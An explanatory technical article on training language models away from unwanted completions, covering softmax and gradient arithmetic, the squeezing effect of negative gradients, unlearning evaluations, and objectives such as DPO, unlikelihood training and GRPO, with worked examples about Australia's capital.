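# Training language models away from specific wrong completions: what negative examples can and cannot do

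## What does it mean to train a model away from a completion?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. A completion is the text the model produces after a prompt, such as an answer to a question, a paragraph, or a single word. Some completions are false, some are harmful, and some give away private or copyrighted material. To make such completions less likely, developers can train the model on negative examples, each of which pairs a prompt with an output the model should not give for it.

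The technique predates today's chatbots. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most likely next word, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human writing. They trained the model to raise the probability of the true next word and lower the probability of chosen "negative candidates", such as words that had already occurred in the passage. Developers now use the same kind of training on facts, refusals and whole chains of reasoning, where it is much harder to tell whether the training has worked as intended.

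### From a prompt to a probability

Language models operate on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most tokens in English are whole words, but *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example of a 12-word German title that takes 27 tokens. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Small models have fewer than a billion, and the largest have trillions.

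Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the prompt. The vectors then pass through many layers, and in each layer an operation called attention lets every position draw information from earlier ones. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, gives the example of "bank", which means one thing near "river" and another near "payments". After the last layer, the vector at the final position is the hidden embedding, the network's numerical representation of the text so far. Every token in the vocabulary also has a vector called its unembedding. The dot product of the hidden embedding and a token's unembedding is that token's logit, a raw score that can be positive or negative.

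A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If z(v) is the logit of token v, then

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)),

where the sum runs over all tokens w in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin work through a vocabulary of four words after the text "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probabilities always sum to one, and none of them is ever exactly zero. Training can therefore make a token very improbable, but softmax leaves it some chance.

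Suppose a model receives the prompt "The capital of Australia is" and gives these probabilities for the next token: Sydney 0.70, Canberra 0.20, Melbourne 0.08, Perth 0.02. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity each city is one token and no other tokens exist. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so we can set Perth's logit to 0, which puts Melbourne at 1.39, Canberra at 2.30 and Sydney at 3.56. Sampling from these probabilities gives the right answer, Canberra, one time in five. Always choosing the most likely token gives Sydney every time, and would still do so after a correction that moved Sydney to 0.50 and Canberra to 0.40.

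To produce a longer answer, the model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this formula. Suppose a model is asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* and gives "Charles" a probability of 0.8, then "Darwin" 0.9. The answer "Charles Darwin" has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability, because logarithms turn products into sums. In this example, the sum is −0.22 + −0.11 = −0.33. A log-probability is zero when the outcome is certain and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

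A completion's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so lowering the probability of any one token makes the whole completion less likely. Training could therefore make "It is certainly Sydney" rare just by teaching the model not to write "certainly", and the model would still name Sydney as Australia's capital.

### What one training step does

Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. The gradient of the loss records, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

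θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue training an existing model on prompts paired with good answers. The loss is minus the log-probability of the given answer. With Canberra as the target, the loss starts at −ln 0.20 = 1.61 and would reach zero if the model gave Canberra probability one. A gradient step on the logits raises the target's logit by one minus its current probability and lowers every other logit by that token's current probability. Canberra's logit changes by +0.80, Sydney's by −0.70, Melbourne's by −0.08 and Perth's by −0.02. After one such step, Canberra's probability is 0.50 and Sydney's is 0.39, while Melbourne's and Perth's barely change.

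A real training step changes the model's parameters rather than changing logits directly, and the model uses the same parameters for every other prompt. An update made for a question about Australia can therefore shift the answer to a question about New Zealand. Developers rely on this effect when they want a correction to carry over to cases they did not train on, but it can also make other answers worse.

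The simplest way to use a negative example is to reverse the sign of the SFT loss. The loss is then the log-probability of Sydney, and gradient descent lowers it. This update is called a negative gradient. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, point to two features that make it harder to analyse than SFT. First, the loss has no lower bound. It is −0.36 when Sydney has probability 0.70, −2.66 at 0.07 and −4.96 at 0.007, and each further tenfold cut lowers it by the same 2.30. Second, the loss doesn't specify which completion should replace Sydney. If two models both give Sydney a probability of 0.10, but one gives Canberra 0.85 and the other gives Melbourne 0.85, their losses are identical. Which of the two training produces depends on the model's starting probabilities and on whatever else the training objective contains.

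*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) draws the same contrast in a practical setting, where a negation in the prompt makes the model's original answer wrong. SFT trains the model to produce a chosen alternative, while unlikelihood training specifies only the answer to avoid.

The SFT step on Canberra already pushed Sydney down more than any other city, so the positive example looks like the better tool for a question with one short, known answer. The case for negative examples is stronger when a good target is missing or hard to produce. For example, a program that fails its tests is plainly wrong, even if nobody has written one that passes. Similarly, if a model should not disclose a home address, the only correct substitute is a refusal.

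### Where negative examples come from and who uses them

Training is on-policy when the outputs it uses come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from people, another model, or an older version of the same model. In the Australian example, a hundred on-policy samples would contain about 70 Sydneys, eight Melbournes and two Perths, so training would target each error in proportion to how often the model makes it. An off-policy list might include Auckland, an error this model almost never makes and that hardly needs correcting. But off-policy data can also show a model good behaviour that it would not yet reliably produce by itself, as Zhao and colleagues note.

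Current practice uses negative examples in preference training, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and unlearning. In preference training, people or another model create a preference pair by marking one of two responses to a prompt as preferred and the other as rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then widens the gap in log-probability between the two, measured against a frozen reference model. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model samples answers to a problem, such as one in mathematics, and a program scores them. Policy gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO then raise the probability of the better samples and lower that of the worse ones. According to Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, DPO dominated openly released models in 2024 and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards came to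 the fore in 2025. The older methods are still used, and *WildTrace* (2026) describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three usual parts of a modern recipe. Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge or outputs from a finished model, typically because they are private, dangerous or under copyright. Of the three uses, unlearning most often applies the negative gradient without a paired positive example.

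Developers can sometimes remove the cause instead. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins more often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after that model's launch, and that a reward signal used to train one optional personality, "Nerdy", had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions, but the habit spread to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking but more common again in GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone found the cause.

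### Five things that "it worked" can mean

The Australian example has the same ambiguity. If a developer trains the model against "Sydney" and reports success, the narrowest reading is that "Sydney" is now less probable after the exact prompt used in training. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can check this quickly, and most methods pass. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), a systematic evaluation of unlearning, found high error rates on the questions used to remove a claim, which was the goal of the training.

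Training would be more useful if it also prevented the same error in other wordings, such as "Australia's capital city is called" or a question about where the country's parliament sits. The evidence for this is much weaker. In the same evaluation, error rates dropped sharply when the questions used wording that the training had not, so the models could again answer much of what they had supposedly lost. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) put each question in nine paraphrases, added unrelated worked questions to the prompt, and counted a fact as surviving if the model produced it in response to any version. This raised measured survival by 6 to 28%, depending on the unlearning method.

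Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, went further by reversing questions. They took 25 facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster and a small Llama model that could answer questions about most of them. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart, and the reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The methods they tested included GradDiff, which combines a negative gradient on the unwanted facts with ordinary training on facts to keep, and NPO, whose updates weaken as the unwanted output becomes less likely. Both used an earlier training set that had no reverse questions.

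| Share of facts or questions answered correctly | Before unlearning | After GradDiff | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger facts, asked directly | 92% | 0% | 16% |
| Challenger facts, asked in reverse | 100% | 8% | 92% |
| General knowledge | 86% | 64% | 85% |
| Similar sentences about other subjects | 36% | 6% | 26% |

After NPO, the model could still supply nearly all the facts when asked reverse questions, although NPO looks fairly successful on the direct questions alone. When Peleg and colleagues used their own training set, which includes reverse questions, the 92% fell to zero, so part of the failure came from the data rather than the method.

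The lower half of the table covers another kind of success, leaving unrelated answers unharmed. GradDiff suppressed the facts far more thoroughly than NPO but lowered the model's general knowledge score by 22 percentage points. Training can also damage answers that merely share a word with the material to be forgotten. Peleg and colleagues asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L, but models trained on the earlier data with any method except the researchers' own gave wrong or garbled replies, because "Challenger" had occurred only in material to be forgotten.

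None of those scores shows whether the replacement is right. If the model answers Melbourne instead of Sydney, it is still wrong, but a test that only looks for Sydney will count this as a success. In unlearning, there may be no right replacement except a refusal. Peleg and colleagues examined what suppressed models produced instead, and found that some of it was gibberish and some was damaging fabrication about a real person. They blame the training objective, which doesn't control what the replacement will be, and their own method adds a refusal as a target.

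Finally, a correction may not survive later training. Companies and users routinely fine-tune finished models, often on text unrelated to the original error. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was trained not to reveal an author's name. The model stopped giving the name, but when researchers supplied the opening words of the answer without the name, it filled in the correct name in about 90% of cases. Training had lowered the probability of the answer mostly by making its sentence template less likely, like the "certainly" of the earlier example, and had left the probability of the name after that template largely unchanged. Later training that happens to restore the template could therefore restore the answer too. Testing whether a correction lasts requires training the model further and asking again, because a low probability for Sydney immediately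 after the correction doesn't show that it will stay low.

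## Where does the probability go when a completion is pushed down?

If training lowers the probability of Sydney by ten percentage points, the other cities together gain ten. For one prompt and one token, a short calculation gives each city's share of that gain, and another wrong answer often gains more than the right one.

### One step on the logits

The loss is log p(y), where y is the unwanted token. In terms of logits,

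log p(y) = z(y) − ln Σ exp(z(w)).

A small rise in z(y) increases the first term by the same amount and the second by p(y) times that amount, so the slope of the loss with respect to z(y) is 1 − p(y). Any other token j appears only in the sum, which gives it a slope of −p(j). Gradient descent moves each logit against its slope:

z(y) ← z(y) − η(1 − p(y))

z(j) ← z(j) + η p(j), for every other token j.

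Pushing a token down is the SFT step with its signs reversed. The unwanted token's logit falls, and every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own current probability.

Suppose a developer pushes down Sydney with η = 1. Sydney's logit changes by −0.30, Canberra's by +0.20, Melbourne's by +0.08 and Perth's by +0.02. Softmax then gives Sydney 0.60, Canberra 0.28, Melbourne 0.10 and Perth 0.02, so Canberra, the right answer, gains the most.

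Pushing down Melbourne instead makes the right answer less likely. Melbourne's logit falls by 0.92, while Sydney's rises by 0.70, Canberra's by 0.20 and Perth's by 0.02. Canberra's logit rises exactly as much as before, but its probability falls because softmax divides its exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. Canberra's exponential grows by a factor of 1.22, while the sum grows by a factor of 1.71, because Sydney's exponential made up most of it and has doubled. Canberra's probability therefore goes from 0.20 to 0.20 × 1.22 / 1.71 = 0.14. The developer has made Melbourne rare, but has also made Sydney, which was already the more common error, more likely.

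| Next token | Before | After a step against Sydney | After a step against Melbourne | After a step against Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Canberra | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Melbourne | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Perth | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

The last column is the most lopsided, where Perth lost 1.6 of its two percentage points but Sydney gained 10.6. Six points of Sydney's gain came from Canberra and three from Melbourne, although the training example mentioned neither city.

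### Which tokens gain

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, give a rule for telling the gainers from the losers. They study on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates text and a teacher model's probabilities determine whether training pushes each token up or down. For a small step against token y, another token gains only if its probability exceeds a threshold that they call the watershed:

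Σ p(w)² − p(y).

A token's probability grows only when its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average change across all tokens, which equals η times the watershed.

In the Australian example, the squared probabilities sum to 0.54. For a step against Sydney, the watershed is 0.54 − 0.70, which is negative, so every other city gains. For a step against Melbourne, it is 0.46, and only Sydney is above it, so only Sydney gains. Zhang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Pushing down the most likely token raises all the others, while pushing down any other token always raises the most likely one and may lower some or all of the rest.

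They also bound how far the unwanted token's probability p falls. To a first approximation, the drop is between ηp(1 − p)² and 2ηp(1 − p)², which is tiny when p is close to zero or one. Errors with a probability near one are therefore slow to fall at first. With η = 1, an error with a probability of 0.99 loses only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points in the first step.

Repeating the step makes the outcome more extreme. Five steps against Sydney lower its probability to 0.02 and raise Canberra's to 0.91. Canberra gains because it started with the second-highest probability, not because it is correct. If Melbourne had started at 0.20 and Canberra at 0.08, the same five steps would have raised Melbourne to 0.91. Starting from the original probabilities, five steps against Melbourne raise Sydney to 0.99 and lower Canberra to below 0.01.

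Pushing down a wrong answer may never help a right answer that starts with almost no probability. Zhang and colleagues simulated a student that gave almost no probability to its teacher's most likely token. Repeated updates eliminated the student's own most likely token, but that token's probability went to other tokens, and the teacher's token stayed near zero.

### The squeezing effect

The name for this pattern comes from *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025). The paper's proofs concern a simple classifier with fixed input features, where training changes only the last layer, which turns features into logits. The logits then move exactly as in the Australian example, except that η is multiplied by the squared length of the feature vector.

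Ren and Sutherland prove that, in this setting, a negative gradient always lowers the probability of its target and always raises that of the most likely other output. What happens to the rest depends on the starting distribution, and here they describe trends rather than guarantees:

- If all outputs start equally likely, they share the target's lost probability equally.
- If the distribution is uneven, likely outputs tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose.
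- If one output holds nearly all the probability, everything else falls.
- The less likely the target was to begin with, the more the remaining outputs lose to the leader.
- Larger learning rates and longer feature vectors amplify all of this.

Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), offers an intuition for why the most likely token gains probability when another is pushed down. A token's softmax probability can fall because its own exponential shrinks or because the sum of all the exponentials grows. An exponential function is steepest where its input is largest, so a small rise in the top logit increases the sum more than the same rise in any other logit. Raising the top logit is therefore the most efficient indirect way to lower the target token's probability.

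The same reasoning explains why pushing down already unlikely targets does the most damage. The exponential of a very unlikely token is a negligible part of the sum, so shrinking it frees almost no probability for other tokens. The upward push on the other logits doesn't weaken, because it depends on their probabilities, not the target's. The most likely token's exponential grows, and nearly all the probability it gains has to come from tokens the update didn't target.

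Ren and Sutherland illustrated this with a simulated classifier of 50 classes. When every class had a probability of about 0.02, a step against class 42 spread the lost probability evenly. They then used a distribution in which classes 5 to 11 were fairly likely and class 11 was the most likely. A step against class 11 moved its probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the others almost unchanged. From the same starting distribution, a step against class 42, which had a probability of roughly 0.00001, sharply raised class 11 and lowered every other class, including 6, 9 and 10. The effect was even more obvious with 1,000 classes. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens and usually consider only a few of them plausible, so their conditions are close to those of the worst case.

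*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same pattern for reinforcement learning. When a sampled token belongs to a poorly scoring answer, the update raises the alternatives' logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternative gets the largest increase.

### Where the probability went in real models

Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on off-policy DPO. The rejected responses there do not come from the model being trained, so the model often assigns them low probability, and by the argument above, squeezing should be strong. They used Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They trained on 5,000 randomly chosen examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback.

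One experiment tracked the probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts, including the preferred and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, answers to unrelated questions, and random strings of words. All of them became less likely as DPO went on. Even the preferred response, which DPO explicitly trains the model to make more likely, lost probability after at most a brief rise. The rejected response lost probability faster, so the gap between the two kept widening and the training objective kept improving.

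The lost probability went to what the paper calls the greedy response. Its average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the training data). Ordinary SFT had raised the preferred response's log-probability from −130 to −90.

To construct the greedy response, the researchers fed the model the preferred response one token at a time and recorded the most likely next token at each position. As Ren's thesis makes clear, the result is not text that the model would write. It need not be grammatical, since each token follows the preferred response rather than the token chosen before it. The researchers also picked the top token afresh at each check, so the rise from −113 to −63 shows that the model's predictions became much more concentrated, but not that the same token stayed the most likely at every position. The predictions also became more concentrated when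 Ren replaced the preferred response with a random string of words.

Another of Ren and Sutherland's experiments supports the claim that squeezing is stronger when the distribution is more peaked. They gave models zero, one or ten epochs of SFT before DPO. Longer SFT makes a model's predictions more peaked and rejected responses less likely. Once DPO began, the tracked responses lost probability fastest in the models that had ten epochs of SFT.

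Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, repeated the measurement on the smallest Pythia model. DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.9 and of rejected responses by 26.4. Unrelated responses fell slightly more than rejected ones, by 27.6, while the most likely tokens gained 5.9. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also found that a response that was neither preferred nor rejected, but had a high probability after SFT, became more likely during DPO.

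Ren and Sutherland suggest that concentration of probability contributes to the familiar problem of a model repeating the same phrase, because sampling from a very peaked distribution keeps returning the same tokens. If so, pushing down rejected responses can cause the repetition that unlikelihood training was designed to fix.

### Training on the rejected responses first

If the harm comes from pushing down improbable responses, making them more probable beforehand should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland therefore trained on both the preferred and the rejected responses in the SFT stage, then ran DPO as usual. In the Australian example, one SFT step towards Melbourne followed by two steps against it leaves Melbourne at 0.03 and Canberra at 0.19, whereas the single step against Melbourne left Canberra at 0.14.

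With the changed SFT stage, the tracked responses in the real models lost probability more slowly than under the standard procedure, and the greedy response gained less. To check whether the answers also improved, the researchers trained a Qwen1.5 model with 1.8 billion parameters under each procedure and gave both versions 1,000 test questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, two older models, judged which version's answer was more helpful. The table shows how often the version with the changed SFT stage won.

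| Epochs of DPO | Wins according to GPT-3.5 Turbo | Wins according to Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Before DPO, the changed version was slightly worse, as expected of a model that had just been trained on the rejected answers. After DPO it was better. Both judges found the largest advantage at four epochs, though they disagreed about its size. Claude's 52% after two epochs could be due to chance, given 1,000 comparisons. The researchers excluded degenerate answers, such as endless repetition, from the comparison. Since squeezing should produce more of these under the standard procedure, the win rates may understate the benefit.

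Mouiche and Bahi's test of the same remedy was less encouraging. Unrelated responses lost 20.3 rather than 27.6, but preferred responses fell by 12.2, slightly more than under ordinary DPO. Their own method weakens the downward push on a rejected response once it becomes improbable. With it, preferred responses gained 1.2 to 1.3, and unrelated ones lost 1.4 to 3.9. This is better evidence that pushing down improbable responses causes the damage, but the method also keeps the upward push on preferred responses strong for longer, which may explain part of the improvement.

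The remedy has a drawback when the rejected material is dangerous or private. Ren considers it generally safe if the rejected response is only slightly worse than the preferred one, but warns that DPO may not fully undo the effect of training on harmful text. Ren's proposed alternatives include removing the sensitive parts before SFT and training first on a varied set of acceptable answers, so that the rejected response is no longer much less probable than the responses around it.

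On-policy training avoids much of the problem without this extra step, because a model's own samples are mostly outputs to which it already assigns high probability. Ren and Sutherland give this as one reason on-policy DPO tends to outperform off-policy DPO, though they did not measure squeezing in on-policy training.

### When several answers are already likely

*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a position where nearly all the probability is split about equally among N tokens instead of concentrated on one. In a mathematics problem, these might be the first words of N different solution methods. The paper shows that a training step against one of the N tokens moves most of that token's lost probability to the other N − 1, and very little to the thousands of unlikely tokens.

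Suppose Sydney and Canberra both start at 0.45, with Melbourne and Perth still at 0.08 and 0.02. A step against Sydney with η = 1 lowers it to 0.24 and raises Canberra to 0.66, while Melbourne and Perth hardly change. A step against Melbourne from the same starting point also helps the right answer, raising both Canberra and Sydney to 0.48. So the squeezing effect is a risk to a correct answer mainly when a wrong one is more probable. If the correct answer is already among the most probable, negative examples can raise its probability.

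RRV and colleagues propose creating such conditions on purpose. Before reinforcement learning, they trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 64 different correct solutions to each problem, all generated by the model itself. On six mathematics benchmarks, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 64 samples was 2.3 to 6.6 percentage points higher than after reinforcement learning without this preparation. These results fit the analysis, but they don't test it directly, because benchmark scores don't measure which tokens received the probability taken from failed attempts. The analysis also assumes that the leading tokens are about equally likely. When they are not, the most likely one increases its lead, as class 11 did in Ren and Sutherland's simulation.

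### What the single-step calculation leaves out

The calculations so far have used only negative examples, but DPO pairs each one with a positive example. If the two share a context and training applies them with equal strength, the changes to all other logits cancel. With η = 1, pushing Melbourne down and Canberra up lowers Melbourne's logit by one, raises Canberra's by one, and leaves Sydney's and Perth's unchanged. There is no squeezing, and the probability of the right answer, Canberra, more than doubles. The probabilities become Sydney 0.54, Canberra 0.42, Melbourne 0.02 and Perth 0.02.

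That result seems to contradict the DPO experiments, where squeezing appeared despite the positive examples. Ren's explanation is that two responses share a context only until they diverge. If the preferred response begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe", the updates cancel for the token after "I". After that token, the preceding text differs between the two responses, so the updates no longer cancel and squeezing can build up over the remaining tokens.

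Ren tested this with a small language model that had a 16-token vocabulary and predicted each token from the previous one alone. The training sequences were random, so there was no pattern to learn. Training on positive sequences alone made the model's predictions flatter, while training on equal numbers of positive and negative tokens made them more peaked. Ren sums this up as "positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite", meaning that each positive example raises the probability of a different token, while the negative examples repeatedly raise whichever token is already most likely. The experiment shows that squeezing can still occur when negative examples are paired with positive ones, but not how much of the fall in the probability of preferred responses it explains in a full-sized model. Similarity between the hidden embeddings of the two responses can also lower the probability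 of the preferred one.

The number of steps also matters, because the push changes during training. In SFT, the steps shrink as the model approaches the target, but with a negative gradient they grow. Over the five steps against Sydney, its logit fell by 0.30, 0.40, 0.56, 0.76 and then 0.92. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as growth in the gap between the model's probabilities and a prediction that puts everything on the unwanted token. The negative gradient multiplies each component of the gap by 1 + ημλ, whereas SFT towards that token would multiply it by 1 − ημλ. Here μ is the squared length of the feature vector and λ measures how sharply the loss curves in that component's direction. The gap therefore widens fastest where the loss is most curved, which Luo and colleagues identify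 as the source of squeezing.

They then changed the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter updates. Their version slightly shifts the last layer's parameters before computing the gradient, which counteracts the growth in the most curved directions. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with optimisers of this type, the probability of the most likely responses stopped growing and that of the preferred responses rose. Softmax makes some squeezing unavoidable in a single negative step, but the amount depends partly on the training procedure.

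The largest simplification is to treat each prompt's logits as if training could adjust them separately, although every position in every text depends on the same parameters. To a first approximation, the change in one token's log-probability is the effect of its own update plus a contribution from every other position in the batch. Each contribution depends on how strongly training pushes at that position and on how closely the two gradients align. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly 100% of tokens moved in the intended direction when an update covered a single position. In actual training, where an update covers many positions, only about 50% did, which is no better than chance. The single-step calculation therefore reliably describes the pressure that one example exerts, but it is a poor way to predict where a particular token will end up after a full training step.

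Some positions have far more influence than others. In one selected batch of 200 positions, Zhang and colleagues found that a single end-of-text token accounted for 32% of the influence that positions had on one another. They traced a serious failure to such tokens. Their student model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and its teacher, Qwen3-8B, marked the end of a response with different tokens. Training pushed down the student's end token, because the teacher gave it a low probability, but hardly raised the teacher's end token, which the student almost never produced. The probability went instead to tokens that continued the text. Responses grew longer and more repetitive, and fewer finished within the length limit. Throughout, the student's predictions overlapped heavily with the teacher's at each position, partly because the student's repetitive text made the teacher more likely to repeat itself too.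 Giving both models the same end token fixed the problem, as did leaving the end token out of the updates.

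## Which training objectives push a completion down, and how hard?

The single-step calculations for negative examples all used the same loss, log p(y), where y is the unwanted token. Other losses also fall as p(y) falls. If a loss depends on nothing but p(y), its gradient is the gradient of log p(y) multiplied by a number, which we can call the weight w. A training step is then

z(y) ← z(y) − ηw(1 − p(y))

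z(j) ← z(j) + ηw p(j), for every other token j.

The choice of loss changes only the size of the step, not its direction.

### One direction, three weights

Minimising log p(y) gives a weight of 1. Unlikelihood training minimises −log(1 − p(y)), which gives a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is short for p(y). Reinforcement learning that penalises an output minimises p(y) on average. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives the logit changes for that case, which correspond to a weight of p. The table applies the three weights to Sydney and Melbourne, with η = 1.

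| Loss to minimise | Weight | Fall in Sydney's logit (p = 0.70) | Fall in Melbourne's logit (p = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| log p (plain negative gradient) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| −log(1 − p) (unlikelihood) | p/(1 − p) | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| p (expected reward) | p | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Raising the learning rate makes any of these steps larger, so the useful comparison is within a row. The plain negative gradient, which papers on unlearning call gradient ascent, pushes Melbourne down three times as hard as Sydney. Unlikelihood pushes Sydney down nearly nine times as hard as Melbourne, and expected reward about three times as hard. The plain negative gradient therefore pushes hardest on errors the model already rarely makes, where the squeezing effect is most harmful. One step with it against Melbourne lowered Canberra from 0.20 to 0.14, while a step with either of the other losses leaves Canberra just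 below 0.20.

The order changes when the model is almost certain of the error. At p = 0.99, the logit falls by 0.01 under the plain loss and under expected reward, but by 0.99 under unlikelihood. Zhu and colleagues count the small step as an advantage of reinforcement learning. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem consists mostly of ordinary words and correct grammar, which the model gives probabilities near one and which training should leave alone. But the small step also means that the probability of a factual error falls slowly when the model is confident in it.

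### Unlikelihood against repetition

Welleck and colleagues designed unlikelihood training as an addition to ordinary training. At each position, their loss is

−log p(true next word) − α Σ log(1 − p(c)),

where the sum runs over the negative candidates c and α sets their influence. The ordinary part pushes every word except the true one down, while the unlikelihood part pushes every word except the candidate up. With one candidate and α = 1, the two effects on the remaining words cancel when the candidate has a probability of 0.5. Above that, all the remaining words gain in logit, and below it they lose.

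The researchers trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. The first stage penalised words already used in the passage. The second stage lasted only 1,500 updates. In it, the model wrote 100-word continuations of 50-word openings, and about half of the updates penalised words in any repeated four-word sequence.

When the model always chose the most likely next word in test continuations, the first stage reduced the share of repeated four-word sequences from 44.2% to 28.3%, and the second reduced it to 5.8%. Applying only the second stage to the ordinary model reduced it to 13.7%. Training on the model's own output therefore reduced repetition more than penalising earlier words in human-written passages did, though combining them reduced it most. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts real text, rose slightly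 from 25.6 to 26.7.

Crowdworkers also preferred the fully trained unlikelihood model's continuations to the ordinary model's 82% of the time. A simpler remedy for repetition is to sample words at random from among the likely ones. When the ordinary model used this method, crowdworkers preferred the unlikelihood model's continuations 59% of the time, which could be due to chance. A small group of language researchers preferred them 83% of the time.

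### What happens to one sampled token

The weight p for expected reward is an average over many samples. Melbourne appears in about eight of every hundred answers. When it appears, the update pushes it down with a weight of 1, which lowers its logit by 0.92. In the other 92 answers, nothing pushes it down directly. The average decrease per answer is therefore 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.07.

Two findings seem to conflict. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as conservative, because likely tokens receive larger updates than unlikely ones. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, show that a sampled token's gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so unlikely tokens receive the larger updates. The results are compatible because the first accounts for how often the model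 samples each token, while the second measures the update to a token that has already been sampled.

PPO and GRPO follow the second pattern. Their losses use the token's current probability divided by its probability at the time of sampling. In the first update after sampling, the two probabilities are equal, so the division cancels the factor p. This leaves a weight of 1, multiplied by the token's advantage, which measures how much better or worse the answer did than expected. Zhu and colleagues argue that their analysis extends to both algorithms because features such as clipping, which limits large changes, don't change the update's direction. They are right about the direction, but the push on a sampled token differs in size from the one they analyze.

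The difference matters because one update averages over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Yang and colleagues divided the tokens in GRPO training on logic puzzles into four bands by probability. Updating only the tokens below 0.25 changed the probabilities of the tokens above 0.75 more than updating only the tokens above 0.75 did. After a full update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens above 0.75 that training was supposed to make more likely became more likely. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The gradient from tokens with a probability below 0.2 was about four times as large as the full gradient, which is possible because contributions from different tokens partly cancel. The gradient from tokens above 0.8 was half as large as the full gradient.

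Yang and colleagues' remedy multiplies each advantage by αp + (1 − α), which moves the weight part of the way from 1 towards p. With this change, a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model performed 35.9% better on the puzzles than with ordinary GRPO. Updating the unlikely tokens before the likely ones instead gave a 38.5% improvement, and combining the two methods gave 46.2%. Both methods affect rewarded and penalised tokens alike, so the gains don't show how much of the harm came from pushing unlikely tokens down.

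### Weights that shrink as training succeeds

DPO compares whole responses rather than single tokens. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, its loss is

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))]),

where π is the current model's probability for the response, π_ref is the reference model's, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The number β sets how costly it is to move away from the reference model.

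*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives this loss from a reinforcement learning problem in which the goal is to maximize reward minus a penalty, scaled by β, for departing from the reference. At the optimum, a response's reward equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. In a standard model of human choice, the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the shared term cancels. Developers can then train directly on the preference pairs, without first building a separate reward model.

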